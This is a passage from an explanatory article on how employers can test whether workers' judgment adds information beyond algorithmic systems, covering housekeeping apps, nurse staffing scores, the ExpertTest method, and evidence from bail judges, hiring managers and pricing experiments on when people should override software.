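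The logs also showed that the app sometimes put the checkouts at the start of the shift. Housekeepers who choose their own order usually alternate them with lighter "stayover" rooms, where the guest is staying another night. UNITE HERE's *Playing Dirty* cites a 2016 study of an all-suite hotel in which checkouts took 82% longer to clean than stayovers. At that ratio, a housekeeper with 10 checkouts and 4 stayovers has about 28% more work than a colleague with 4 checkouts and 10 stayovers, although both have 14 rooms.

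Some hotels allow for this by giving rooms different numbers of credits, but credits leave things out too. Luz Nuñez, who works at a resort near Palm Springs, has to earn 420 credits a day, each worth roughly one expected minute of cleaning. She told Proof News that the system doesn't account for how dirty a room is, such as when guests come back from a music festival and leave glitter all over the furniture.

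A hotel may reasonably want a VIP's room ready first, so a zigzag route doesn't prove that the software is bad. The reviewer should ask whether the objective function accounts for the extra walking. The union's Aramayo blames managers' decisions, "or indecisions", about how to configure the software, and a spokesperson for the vendor, Amadeus, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) that each hotel can adapt the app to its needs.

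One hotel on the US West Coast had chosen app settings that left more decisions to its staff. *Working Together* (Spektor, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports on a three-day visit there in May 2023 and interviews with 60 people. The union contract guaranteed housekeepers the right to choose the order in which they cleaned rooms. The app didn't directly support this, so housekeepers pressed "come back later" until the room they wanted appeared.

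A dispatcher, whom the paper calls Dana, assigned extra rooms by hand whenever a guest didn't want service. She knew all 38 housekeepers on duty by voice, knew their seniority and their sections of the hotel, and counted credits in her head. Software could do much of this. A list of sections already existed, although Dana found it confusing, and any spreadsheet can add up credits. Her method also had drawbacks. Several people complained that dispatching was slow, and housekeepers felt that their requests went unanswered. But her knowledge of each person's strengths and preferences would be harder to replace.

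Housekeepers at this hotel often cleaned several rooms before marking any as complete, against their supervisors' instructions. A scheduler that learned from the app's data would therefore learn the wrong cleaning times. The same would happen with maintenance jobs that staff close in batches on a Friday.

Housekeepers report skipped breaks, stress and strain. Aramayo argues that longer routes make people rush and that rushing causes injuries, which is plausible in a job with a high injury rate. But Spektor and colleagues didn't measure effects, and the Russell Sage Foundation, which is funding interviews and a national survey, says research on how these apps affect housekeepers' jobs is limited. The benefits are no better documented than the harms. Amadeus advertises double-digit productivity gains and savings of $166 per room per year. One housekeeper told Proof News that the app is useful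 for seeing her list and ordering sheets.

In late 2022, major employers on the Las Vegas Strip agreed to let housekeepers choose the order of their rooms and to keep them mostly near their stations. *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026), a sympathetic account, credits the agreement to data the housekeepers gathered themselves. It also says that contract rights over new technology now cover about two-thirds of the union's members. The hotels could settle much of the argument by comparing walking, injuries and rooms cleaned before and after the change.

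### Nurses and the staffing score

Some hospitals use software to score each patient's acuity (how ill or fragile they are) and predict how many hours of nursing care they will need. According to Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*, such scores have influenced how many nurses hospitals call in for a shift and how many patients each nurse has.

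National Nurses United, a US union, surveyed nurses in early 2024. Half said their employer used such a system, and 69% of those said their own assessments didn't match its scores. The union says this is because the software leaves out many of a patient's educational, psychosocial and emotional needs.

The 69% doesn't show how often the scores are wrong, because most nurses could truthfully report disagreeing with a tool whose scores usually match their judgment. UCLA Health's *Nurses' feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool* describes a hospital that checks its own tool against bedside nurses every year. The match was 98% after the first year and just under 90% in the latest check. If a tool's scores match a nurse's judgment for 90% of patients, a nurse who compares 11 patients has a 1 − 0.9^11, or 69%, chance of finding at least one mismatch.

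A director of nursing at UCLA considers the mismatches more useful than the match rate, because they show where the tool needs work. Reviewers elsewhere should also record the direction and size of each mismatch. If the errors cancel out, a ward gets the right number of staff, but one nurse may still have all the hardest patients. If the scores are consistently too low, the whole shift is short of staff.

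Neither the survey nor the match rate measures harm to patients or shows whether a nurse who disagrees with a score is right. Evaluators have had more success checking a different kind of hospital software, the sepsis alerts sold by Epic. Scientific American reports that later evaluations found the alerts substantially less accurate than marketed, though Epic says it has since released a better version.

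A hospital could check a staffing score by comparing falls, missed care and unplanned transfers on shifts where nurses thought the score was too low with those on shifts where they agreed with it. It can't check the score against the hours of care each patient received, as it would check a sepsis alert against the eventual diagnosis, because those hours depend partly on how many nurses the hospital scheduled based on the score.

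### Drivers who leave the planned route

Delivery drivers also depart from the routes their software plans. A driver may know that a loading bay closes at noon, or that one parking space will serve three buildings. In 2021, Amazon used such departures as training data in a public routing challenge. Teams used past routes to predict the order in which drivers actually made their stops. This is a promising way to get unrecorded skill into a system, because nobody has to put the skill into words.

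The order of stops shows what a driver did, but not why, or whether the planned order would have been quicker. A model could learn to repeat a detour around roadworks that have since finished. The same problem arises when packers deviate from a program's box instructions. The employer needs data on each deviation and its outcome, such as the time taken and any failed deliveries.

Discipline can spoil this kind of data. Aramayo told the Senate in 2025 that employers were monitoring drivers' every movement and punishing them for minor traffic violations. If drivers also expect to be punished for leaving the planned route, they will follow it even when they know a better one, and a model trained on their journeys will learn little except the original plan.

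Harrison reports that drivers at one major tech company got a monitoring system turned into a safety programme that replaced discipline with coaching and joint reviews of routes and workloads. Harrison gives no figures for crashes or deliveries, so the effect on either is unknown. But in a joint review, an employer can ask drivers why they left the route, which the tracking data doesn't show.

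## Testing whether workers' judgment adds information

Employers need to check workers' judgments against what happened, even after hearing the reasons for them. A driver may have a sensible reason for leaving the software's planned route and still finish later than if they had followed it. A technician who is sure that a pump is about to fail may be wrong.

### The case against expert judgment

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that most of the experts were clinical psychologists predicting things like academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study.

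Later research mostly reached the same conclusion. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average than experts. Kahneman and Klein report that 63 of the 136 studies favoured the formula, 65 found no difference and 8 favoured the expert.

Statistical models can outperform people partly because people are inconsistent and often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. In a 1970 study by Goldberg, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A model of a technician's past decisions might likewise do better than the technician when given the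 same readings, because it applies the same rule every time.

This evidence applies more directly to managers than to mechanics. The meta-analysis left out nonhuman subjects such as the weather, so it doesn't cover pumps or railway switches. But job turnover was one of the subjects that formulas predicted much better than people did, which is a reason to doubt managers who claim to know which recruits will stay.

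An employer can accept this evidence and still use what experts notice. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish clinical from mechanical prediction by how someone combines the information. Clinical prediction relies on informal thought and sometimes discussion, while mechanical prediction uses a fixed procedure such as an equation. Either method can use an interviewer's ratings. Similarly, a formula can use a technician's observation that a pump sounds dry if somebody records it.

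### Two conditions for trusting experience

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuition, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, whose intuition often served them well. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert, but they mostly agreed that the situation has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues and that the person needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

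Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could recognize a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviews about particular cases revealed the signs they used, including some that the medical literature had not described. By contrast, experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers, probably because nobody can predict such events.

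A reviewer can apply the two conditions to each kind of judgment separately. The answers below are likely ones, and the workplace may differ.

| Judgment | Are there reliable cues? | Does the person soon learn the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Technician: has this repair cleared the fault? | Yes, the machine runs or it doesn't | Within minutes, but not whether the repair will last |
| Technician: will this bearing last until the next service? | Probably, such as noise and heat | Seldom, if crews replace suspect bearings early or a colleague takes the next call |
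| Shift manager: how many people will tomorrow's shift need? | Often, such as bookings and the day of the week | The next day |
| Shift manager: who would do this job best? | Perhaps, from daily contact | Only for the person who got the job |
| Shift manager: who will still work here in two years? | Weak ones | Two years later |

Kahneman and Klein think professionals are normally skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. A technician's good record at finding faults is therefore weak evidence that he can forecast them. His confidence is also weak evidence, because people tend to feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy.

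Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. Similarly, a shift manager can give only easy jobs to a worker he considers weak, so she never gets the practice that might prove him wrong.

### Why accuracy is the wrong comparison

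A worker can forecast less accurately than the model and still have information the model lacks access to, so comparing their accuracy doesn't settle whether the worker's judgment adds information.

Suppose 100 pumps have identical readings, and 10 of them will fail within three months. The model can't tell them apart, so it gives each a 10% risk. If it must predict yes or no for each pump, its most accurate prediction is that none will fail, which is right about 90 pumps. A technician flags 20 pumps, and 8 of them fail. She is wrong about the 12 flagged pumps that keep running and the 2 unflagged pumps that fail, so she is right about 86.

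The model is more accurate than she is, but a pump that she flagged had a 40% chance of failing, compared with 2.5% for one that she didn't, and nothing in the readings separates the two groups. An employer who discarded her judgment because she was less accurate would lose information about which pumps are more likely to fail.

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a technician who beats the model has information missing from its data. She may only be making better use of the same readings, in which case a better model could perform as well without her judgment.

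### How ExpertTest works

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) illustrates the idea with patients whose chest X-rays are identical. If a doctor can reliably tell which of them has a collapsed lung, the doctor must have information that the X-ray doesn't contain. In 2023, the same three researchers and several colleagues published ExpertTest, a statistical test based on this idea.

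The test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that it tries to reject. Here the assumption is that the worker's judgment adds nothing to the recorded data:

P(outcome | recorded data, judgment) = P(outcome | recorded data)

If that is true, exchanging the judgments on two cases with the same recorded data should make no systematic difference to how well the judgments fit the outcomes. The procedure is as follows:

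1. Pair up cases whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the worker's actual judgments.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two judgments. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, say 1,000.
5. Find how often the swapped judgments did at least as well as the real ones, breaking ties at random. That share is, very nearly, the p-value, which is the probability of a result this good if the judgments add nothing.

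Swapping the worker's judgments within a pair changes the number of errors only if the two cases had different judgments and different outcomes. Most pairs don't meet both conditions, so they don't affect the result.

The 2023 study applied this to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to admit them or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score, uses nine facts about the patient, such as pulse and blood pressure. Admission was the right decision if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days.

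| Pairs of patients | Informative pairs | Informative pairs the doctors got right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808, including 265 that were not exactly alike | 70 | 66 | below 0.001 |

Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine facts, 44 were informative. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of those 44, which is very unlikely to be luck.

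Yet the doctors' decisions were correct for only 55% of patients, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 would have been correct for 79%. The doctors had good reason not to follow that rule, because it would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed the hospital, and they sent home only about 1%. A more cautious rule, which admitted everyone with a score above 1, would have sent home 2% of those patients and been correct for 60% of patients overall. On these figures, following the score would arguably have led to better decisions, even though the doctors knew things it left out.

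The study doesn't establish what those things were. One candidate is whether the patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous and are not among the nine facts. If that explains the result, a hospital could give the system much of the doctors' advantage by adding a field for it. A reviewer in any workplace should therefore match cases on everything the proposed system will use, and repeat the test whenever the vendor adds an input. If the workers' advantage then disappears, the new input probably provides the information that gave them that advantage.

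### An example with 20 pairs of pumps

Suppose a company asks a technician to log which pumps she expects to fail, then pairs pumps that had identical readings in the same week. Most pairs are uninformative because both pumps kept running or she flagged neither. In 20 pairs, she flagged one pump and exactly one of the two failed. In 15 of those 20, the pump she flagged was the one that failed.

If her flags add nothing, each of those 20 pairs is equally likely to be a success or a failure. Of the 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of results, 21,700 have at least 15 successes, so the probability of doing so well by luck is about 2%. ExpertTest would give a slightly lower figure because of how it breaks ties.

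So she very probably knows something the sensors don't record, but 20 pairs are too few to show how much. Her true success rate in such pairs could plausibly be from 51% to 91%.

The company should also decide in advance whom it will test, because if ten technicians were all guessing, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one of them got 15 or more out of 20 right. A technician who scores lower may still be skilled, since someone whose true success rate is 75% would get 15 or more right only about 62% of the time.

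The worker should log each flag before seeing the model's forecast, because she might otherwise copy it or depart from it to make a point. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for keeping the two judgments separate. In its model, a decision-maker and an adviser each recommend an option, but an observer sees only the result of the decision-maker's choice. If both choose at the same time, a suitable scoring rule will eventually identify which of the two is better informed, but no scoring rule can do so in general if one reacts to the other's choice.

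Babichenko also finds that such a contest can lead to worse decisions. With two options, a scoring rule that reliably identifies the better-informed party can guarantee at most half of the best possible results, which choosing at random would also achieve. The finding assumes that both parties care only about winning, and most technicians care about more than that. It is still a good reason not to attach a bonus or a threat of redundancy to the test.

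### When a flag leads to a repair

The example also assumed that nobody acted on the flags. Suppose instead that a crew goes out for each flag and, in 12 of the 15 pairs where the technician was right, repairs the pump before it fails. Neither pump in those pairs then fails, so the pairs drop out of the test. She is left with 3 successes and 5 errors and appears to be guessing, and her record would look even worse if the crew prevented more of the failures she flagged.

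If opening a healthy pump damages it, a flag can also cause the trouble it predicts, as the typhoid doctor's predictions did. Inspecting the parts helps with both problems. A fitter who doesn't know which pumps she flagged could examine parts from the flagged pumps and their unflagged twins, and the company could count heavy wear as the outcome. Where a failure would cost little and endanger nobody, the company could also keep her flags sealed for three months so that nobody acts on them.

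In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) extended ExpertTest to actions that may change the outcome. They studied five advisers at Georgia State University, in a programme that combined regular meetings with software that flagged students at risk. The advisers logged which of 20 kinds of help they gave. An action counted as expert if it improved the student's result, the adviser chose it because of something the algorithm didn't know, and that circumstance made the action help more. In one example, an adviser learned that a student couldn't walk far and planned a timetable with classrooms close together.

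Schechtman and colleagues prove that the recorded data, actions and outcomes alone can never establish all of this, because different causes can leave identical records. The same problem arose with the pumps that a technician greased according to how they sounded.

The test also covers actions that go with bad outcomes, since advisers may give the most help to students in trouble. Five of the 20 kinds of help passed the test in one direction or the other. Students who had help with a degree plan tended to get high grades, while those warned about slow progress tended to get low ones. The warnings may have done harm, but more likely the advisers had spotted a problem. Their notes often mention personal circumstances and money troubles that the software had no record of. If technicians wrote a one-line reason for each flag at the time, a reviewer could likewise see what they knew that the data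 left out.

The paper's estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly expert is generous because it counts every use of the five kinds of help that passed (5,615 of 8,385 actions), although some may have been routine. The researchers also matched students only on the current semester and facts from the time they enrolled, so an adviser who merely looked up last term's grades might have passed. Matching pumps on age and type but not on last month's vibration readings would create the same problem.

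### Too many readings and too few failures

Identical pairs become scarcer as a system records more readings for each pump. If each reading falls into one of five bands, three readings allow 125 combinations and ten allow nearly 10 million. Pairing pumps that are only similar is risky, because the technician may have flagged one of them for a small difference that the sensors also recorded. The last row of the emergency-room table has this weakness.

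Alur and colleagues (2024) test whether human judgment adds information by grouping cases that a chosen set of algorithms can't usefully distinguish, even if the data differ. A simple version for maintenance would be to sort pumps by the model's risk score, then check whether pumps the technician flagged fail more often than unflagged ones with nearly the same score. If they do, the technician adds information that this particular model lacks. An approver needs to know that, though a better model might later capture the same information.

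The paper's main example uses 500 chest X-rays and eight algorithms from a public competition. On average, three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But all eight algorithms flagged the same 148 patients as having a partly or fully collapsed lung. Among them, the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of those who didn't have one, but missed between 7% and 27% of those who did. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they found something in the images that the eight algorithms had missed. Newer software may well detect it too.

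Grouping doesn't solve a shortage of failures. If 5% of a site's 100 pumps fail each quarter, the technician flags 10%, and she is right in three out of four informative pairs, only about 2.7% of all pairs will be informative. Collecting 20 informative pairs would take roughly 740 pairs, or nearly four years, even if every pump had an exact match. Several sites could pool their records, but the result would describe their technicians as a group. A small site may have to rely on interviews and inspected parts instead.

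### Skills that are not forecasts

ExpertTest works only for judgments that someone can write down before the outcome is known. A fitter may be very good at aligning shafts but bad at predicting which pump will fail next, and the work order may say "replaced bearing" whether the work was good or bad. Schechtman and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with advisers who recommend a timetable to every student. Checking whether they recommended one can't show any skill in choosing the courses. A better way to assess a fitter's repair skill is to compare how long repairs last on similar machines.

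A shift manager's choice of who does which job is also hard to test this way. The employer sees how the chosen worker did, but not how anyone else would have done, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the problem is worse when the person choosing the cases has information that the algorithm lacks. The data may then support only a range of answers about whether the algorithm would do better. A precise answer requires assuming that chance determines which outcomes are missing among cases with the same recorded data. That assumption fails when a manager relies on unrecorded knowledge, so comparing the manager with the software takes an experiment like the one in Peru.

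### What the information is worth

A judgment can add information and still be worth nothing to the employer, because information has value only if it changes a decision. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure that value as

(best expected result using the model and the worker's judgment) − (best expected result using the model alone)

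An analyst trains one model with the worker's judgments and another without them, then compares the results of the two models' decisions on new cases.

In the earlier example of 100 pumps, the technician's flags add information but save no money. A missed failure costs $25,000 and a false alarm $500, so a visit is worthwhile at any risk above about 2%. Without her flags, every pump has a 10% risk and the company should visit them all, which means 90 false alarms at a total cost of $45,000. With her flags, the unflagged pumps still have a 2.5% risk, so the company should still visit every pump.

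If a false alarm instead costs $2,000, the cut-off rises to about 7.4%. Without her flags, the company should still visit every pump, at a cost of $180,000. With them, it can visit only the 20 she picked. The 12 false alarms and 2 missed failures then cost $74,000, so her judgment saves $106,000.

The company will get that benefit only if somebody combines the two sources well. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains how this can happen. In its model, a person who used a forecast perfectly could never do worse for having it, so any loss must come from using it badly. The possible gain also shrinks the more the person's information overlaps with the AI's.

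A technician who hears a rough bearing and a sensor that reports vibration may both be responding to the same wear. Treating them as two independent warnings would make a failure seem more likely than it is. A company with enough past cases can reduce that risk by adding the technician's warnings to the model as another input, which the model would weight the same way every time. Without enough cases, someone has to decide for each pump whether to follow the technician or the forecast.

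## Deciding when workers may override the system

An employer that uses both a forecast and a worker's judgment has to decide which one prevails when they disagree. Four arrangements are common, and one workplace can use different ones for different decisions.

| Arrangement | What the worker can do | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| No override | Report a problem, but not change the order | Wrong overrides would be expensive, and a test such as ExpertTest on plenty of cases has found no sign that workers know more than the system |
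| Override with a reason | Depart from the order and record why | Workers probably know something relevant, but nobody has measured how much |
| Override within limits | Change some things, or change them by a set amount | A mistake is cheap in one direction and expensive in the other |
| Advice only | Decide freely, with the system's suggestion on the screen | Good evidence shows that workers add information, or conditions change faster than the data |

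Under every arrangement, anyone who sees immediate danger must be able to stop the job. Legal requirements for human oversight may also rule out the first row.

The time a worker has to decide affects how an employer should ask for the reason for an override. A driver with a few seconds to choose a turning can't fill in a form first, so requiring one amounts to a ban on overriding. The driver should be able to act and explain at the end of the run. A planner changing tomorrow's roster has time to write a reason and ask a colleague.

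An employer can weigh the cost of error with the same kind of sum as for false alarms. Allowing a certain kind of override pays, on average, when

q × G > (1 − q) × L

where q is the share of those overrides that turn out to be right, G is what a right one saves and L is what a wrong one costs. With the earlier pump costs, a technician who adds a visit needs to be right only about 2% of the time, the same cut-off as for an alarm. If she cancels one, she saves $500 when the pump is healthy but loses $25,000 when it fails, so she has to be right more than 98% of the time.

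At those costs, the employer should let technicians add visits freely but require a second opinion before they cancel one. A railway would need a stricter rule for adding visits, because every extra visit puts people near moving trains.

### Packers who choose a bigger box

Packers in Alibaba's warehouses get instructions from software about which items to put in which box, and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box, and that these departures slowed packing.

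The study distinguishes two reasons for departing from the software's instructions. In an "information deviation", the packer knows something the software doesn't and has a better solution, perhaps because an item is an awkward shape. In a "complexity deviation", the packer can't follow the instruction exactly, or would rather not, perhaps because everything fits only after several attempts.

If packers override the system because they know something missing from its data, the employer should preserve their right to override or add that information to the data. If they override it because the instruction is too fiddly, the employer should change the instruction, since a ban on overrides would leave them struggling with the same box.

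Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They tested this in 2018 on 782,360 packages and 757 workers, randomly assigning orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages the model picked out, the new algorithm reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and reduced average packing time by 4.5%.

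Those rates appear in both the published abstract and the accepted version. Northwestern University's listing of the same paper, under Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), gives 30.1% and 24.5%. The difference hardly matters, since the fall is 5.6 percentage points in the listing and 5.7 in the other two versions.

Random assignment and the large number of packages make the time saving credible, but it applies only to the packages the model picked out. The result also doesn't show how often the packers had been right, so the model may have learned their bad habits along with their good ones, as it could from drivers' detours. Larger boxes also use more cardboard, which evaluators should weigh against the time saved.

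### Judges who overrule an algorithm

The strongest evidence against letting people override a system at will comes from courtrooms. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scored each defendant on facts such as age and previous arrests, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020.

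A strict judge will see less misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, simply by releasing fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and on average their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% did worse than if they had picked the same number of people at random, though that figure is much less certain, with a plausible range of 41% to 97%.

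The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and had similar experience. Both groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, but they seem to have differed in how they used everything else in the file, such as a pretrial officer's notes. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave far more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher on low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

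The algorithm was a simple points system. When Angelova and colleagues replaced it with a machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%. An employer should therefore review override rights after a major software update, because workers who could beat the old version may not beat the new one.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test or a price

Hiring managers can make similar mistakes. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that used a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire whomever they liked. Those who more often chose a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one ended up with staff who left sooner. A manager whose rate of such exceptions was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed for about 6% less time.

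The data don't show whether a green applicant had turned the job down, so some of those exceptions may not have been the managers' choice. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy, which makes that explanation less likely. They also found no sign that the managers were choosing faster workers over more loyal ones.

Frequent overriding was a warning sign among these managers, but it didn't show which of them had good judgment. An employer therefore can't assume that the person who overrides most is the worst or the best at deciding when to override.

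*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* found that merchants' overrides of the software at a car-parts chain reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. One likely reason is that newer products have less sales history for the software to learn from. Technicians may have the same advantage over maintenance software when a machine is newly installed.

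*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando, which employed three of the four researchers. Managers there could discount a product below the price an algorithm had set. The company blocked some of these discounts at random without telling the managers.

In the first experiment, it blocked only discounts that a forecast had placed in the worse half, and profit on those products rose. In the second, which covered about 650,000 products, it blocked discounts from both halves. Revenue on the affected products fell by 38%, with no clear change in profit overall, but blocking discounts from the better half reduced profit.

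Each experiment lasted about two weeks, too short to measure the cost of unsold clothes. The managers also set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm priced each country separately, so some of the managers' bad results may reflect a crude method more than bad judgment about fashion.

An employer could use a forecast like Zalando's to block only the overrides predicted to do worst. The danger is that the forecast has the same gaps as the system it protects. If a technician wants to visit a pump because it sounds dry, but no sensor records the sound, the forecast will rate the visit as pointless. An employer that screens overrides this way should let a random share of the rejected ones go ahead, to find out what the forecast gets wrong.

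### How much of this applies to manual work

The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which the defendant attended by video and which generally lasted less than five minutes. They never found out whether the people they detained would have behaved well if released. A technician, by contrast, can examine the machine in person and often learns within minutes whether a repair has worked.

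A shift manager who picks names from a screen is much closer to the judge's position. So it is reasonable to start by giving technicians who diagnose faults wider override rights than managers who predict how people will perform, and to adjust both as results come in. But hands-on workers can also make bad overrides. The Alibaba packers had the items in front of them, and their departures from the system's instructions still slowed the work on average.

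### How a right to override becomes empty

A company can keep an override button and still prevent workers from using it. In July 2026, Business Insider reported that managers in some Amazon warehouses kept overriding software that recommends where to place staff. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, describes internal documents containing plans to enforce the recommendations and listing fewer manual interventions among the measures of success for 2026. Amazon disputes the report's premise, saying that it is testing the software in a small number of warehouses and that managers still make the final decision.

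A target like that rewards a manager for accepting bad recommendations as well as good ones. The managers complained that the software cut staff after brief dips in parcel volume, which sounds like useful private information. A weaker objection came from a manager who asked whether the software took into account that Henry, who is 6 foot 3, was far better at catching up on a backlog than Henrietta, who is 67 and under 5 feet tall. He may be, but their past work would be better evidence than their age and height.

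Blame has a similar effect. Suppose a technician is 70% sure that the software is wrong. If her employer investigates failures only when they follow an override, overriding carries a 30% risk of trouble for her and obeying carries none, so she will probably obey. Investigating failures the same way whether or not the worker followed the system would remove this incentive.

Research on bail suggests that people respond to this kind of protection. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even though the algorithm's risk predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a mistake has milder consequences for a judge who can point to a recommendation.

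More scrutiny doesn't necessarily improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed an algorithm's recommendations to detain defendants much more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct changed little.

Habit can lead people to accept every recommendation unchecked or to ignore good ones. At the fashion chain Zara, a tool for setting sale prices raised revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that after the full launch in 2010, many managers still set prices by how quickly stock would run out. Showing them the revenue figure that the tool was maximizing made no significant difference. When Zara added a reference point for comparison, franchise managers followed the tool 9.5 percentage points more often,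 up from 46.4%, even though they could still override it.

The system's log can help a reviewer tell these problems apart.

| What makes the right empty | What to look for in the log |
|---|---|
| A target for fewer overrides | Overrides fall when the target begins, but late jobs and return visits don't; manual edits to hours or job times increase |
| Blame | Overrides stop after a colleague is disciplined, or nearly all of them err on the side of caution |
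| Lack of time | Workers override less in busy hours on the same kinds of job, or open the override screen and abandon it |
| Habit | Workers accept within a second or two, even when the order is plainly wrong, such as a job already finished |
| Supervisors who undo overrides | A second change soon afterwards restores the system's choice |

For example, if workers override 60 of 1,000 recommendations in quiet hours but 15 of 1,000 similar ones in busy hours, they probably lack the time to override when busy. A low override rate alone is hard to interpret, because a very good system would also produce one.

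The log should record the worker's choice on each recommendation, when the recommendation appeared and when the worker acted on it. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers put off orders that the software recommended and rushed to place orders that it didn't. A log with only "accepted" and "rejected" would miss the delays. The employer should also promise in writing not to use the log for discipline, or the log will discourage overrides.

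### Scoring overrides when nobody sees the alternative

According to IT之家, Amazon argued in company documents that it couldn't really measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. This is partly true, because when a worker overrides a recommendation, nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out, which is known as the selective labels problem. But a company doesn't have to enforce every recommendation to measure accuracy.

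Suppose a dispatcher overrides the scheduler on 100 of 1,000 jobs. Those 100 jobs take 3 hours each on average, including return visits, and the other 900 take 1.5. She may be stepping in mainly on hard jobs, so the difference doesn't show that her overrides were bad.

Rejecting some overrides at random would give a fairer comparison. Suppose the software rejects 20 of the 100 overrides this way and sends the technician it originally chose. If those 20 jobs average 3.6 hours and the 80 jobs where her choice stood average 3, her overrides save about 0.6 hours each. If job times typically vary by 1.5 hours either side of the average, the true effect could still be anything from a loss of 0.1 hours to a saving of 1.3. Four times as many overrides would narrow that to a saving of between 0.2 and 1.0 hours.

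Overrides made for safety must stay out of the lottery. Zalando could keep its experiment secret because the managers were only proposing prices, but a dispatcher will notice when a technician they didn't choose turns up. The employer should explain the lottery beforehand and make clear that refusing an override is not a criticism of the person who made it.

Where a lottery is unacceptable, the employer may be able to compare crews. Suppose a technician is allowed to skip alarms on small ventilation fans, whose failure costs little. She gets 100 alarms and skips 30, and 3 of those fans fail. The fair comparison is with skipping the 30 alarms that the model rated least risky. She skipped 18 of those, and 1 fan failed. She visited the other 12, so nobody knows how many of them would have failed without her. Following the model could have led to anywhere from 1 to 13 failures, so the employer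 can't tell whether her choices were better or worse than the model's.

Angelova and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. The share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether they assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant. They got a usable answer because the court's rota assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges released nearly everyone the algorithm rated low-risk. From those judges' cases, they could see how such defendants behave when released.

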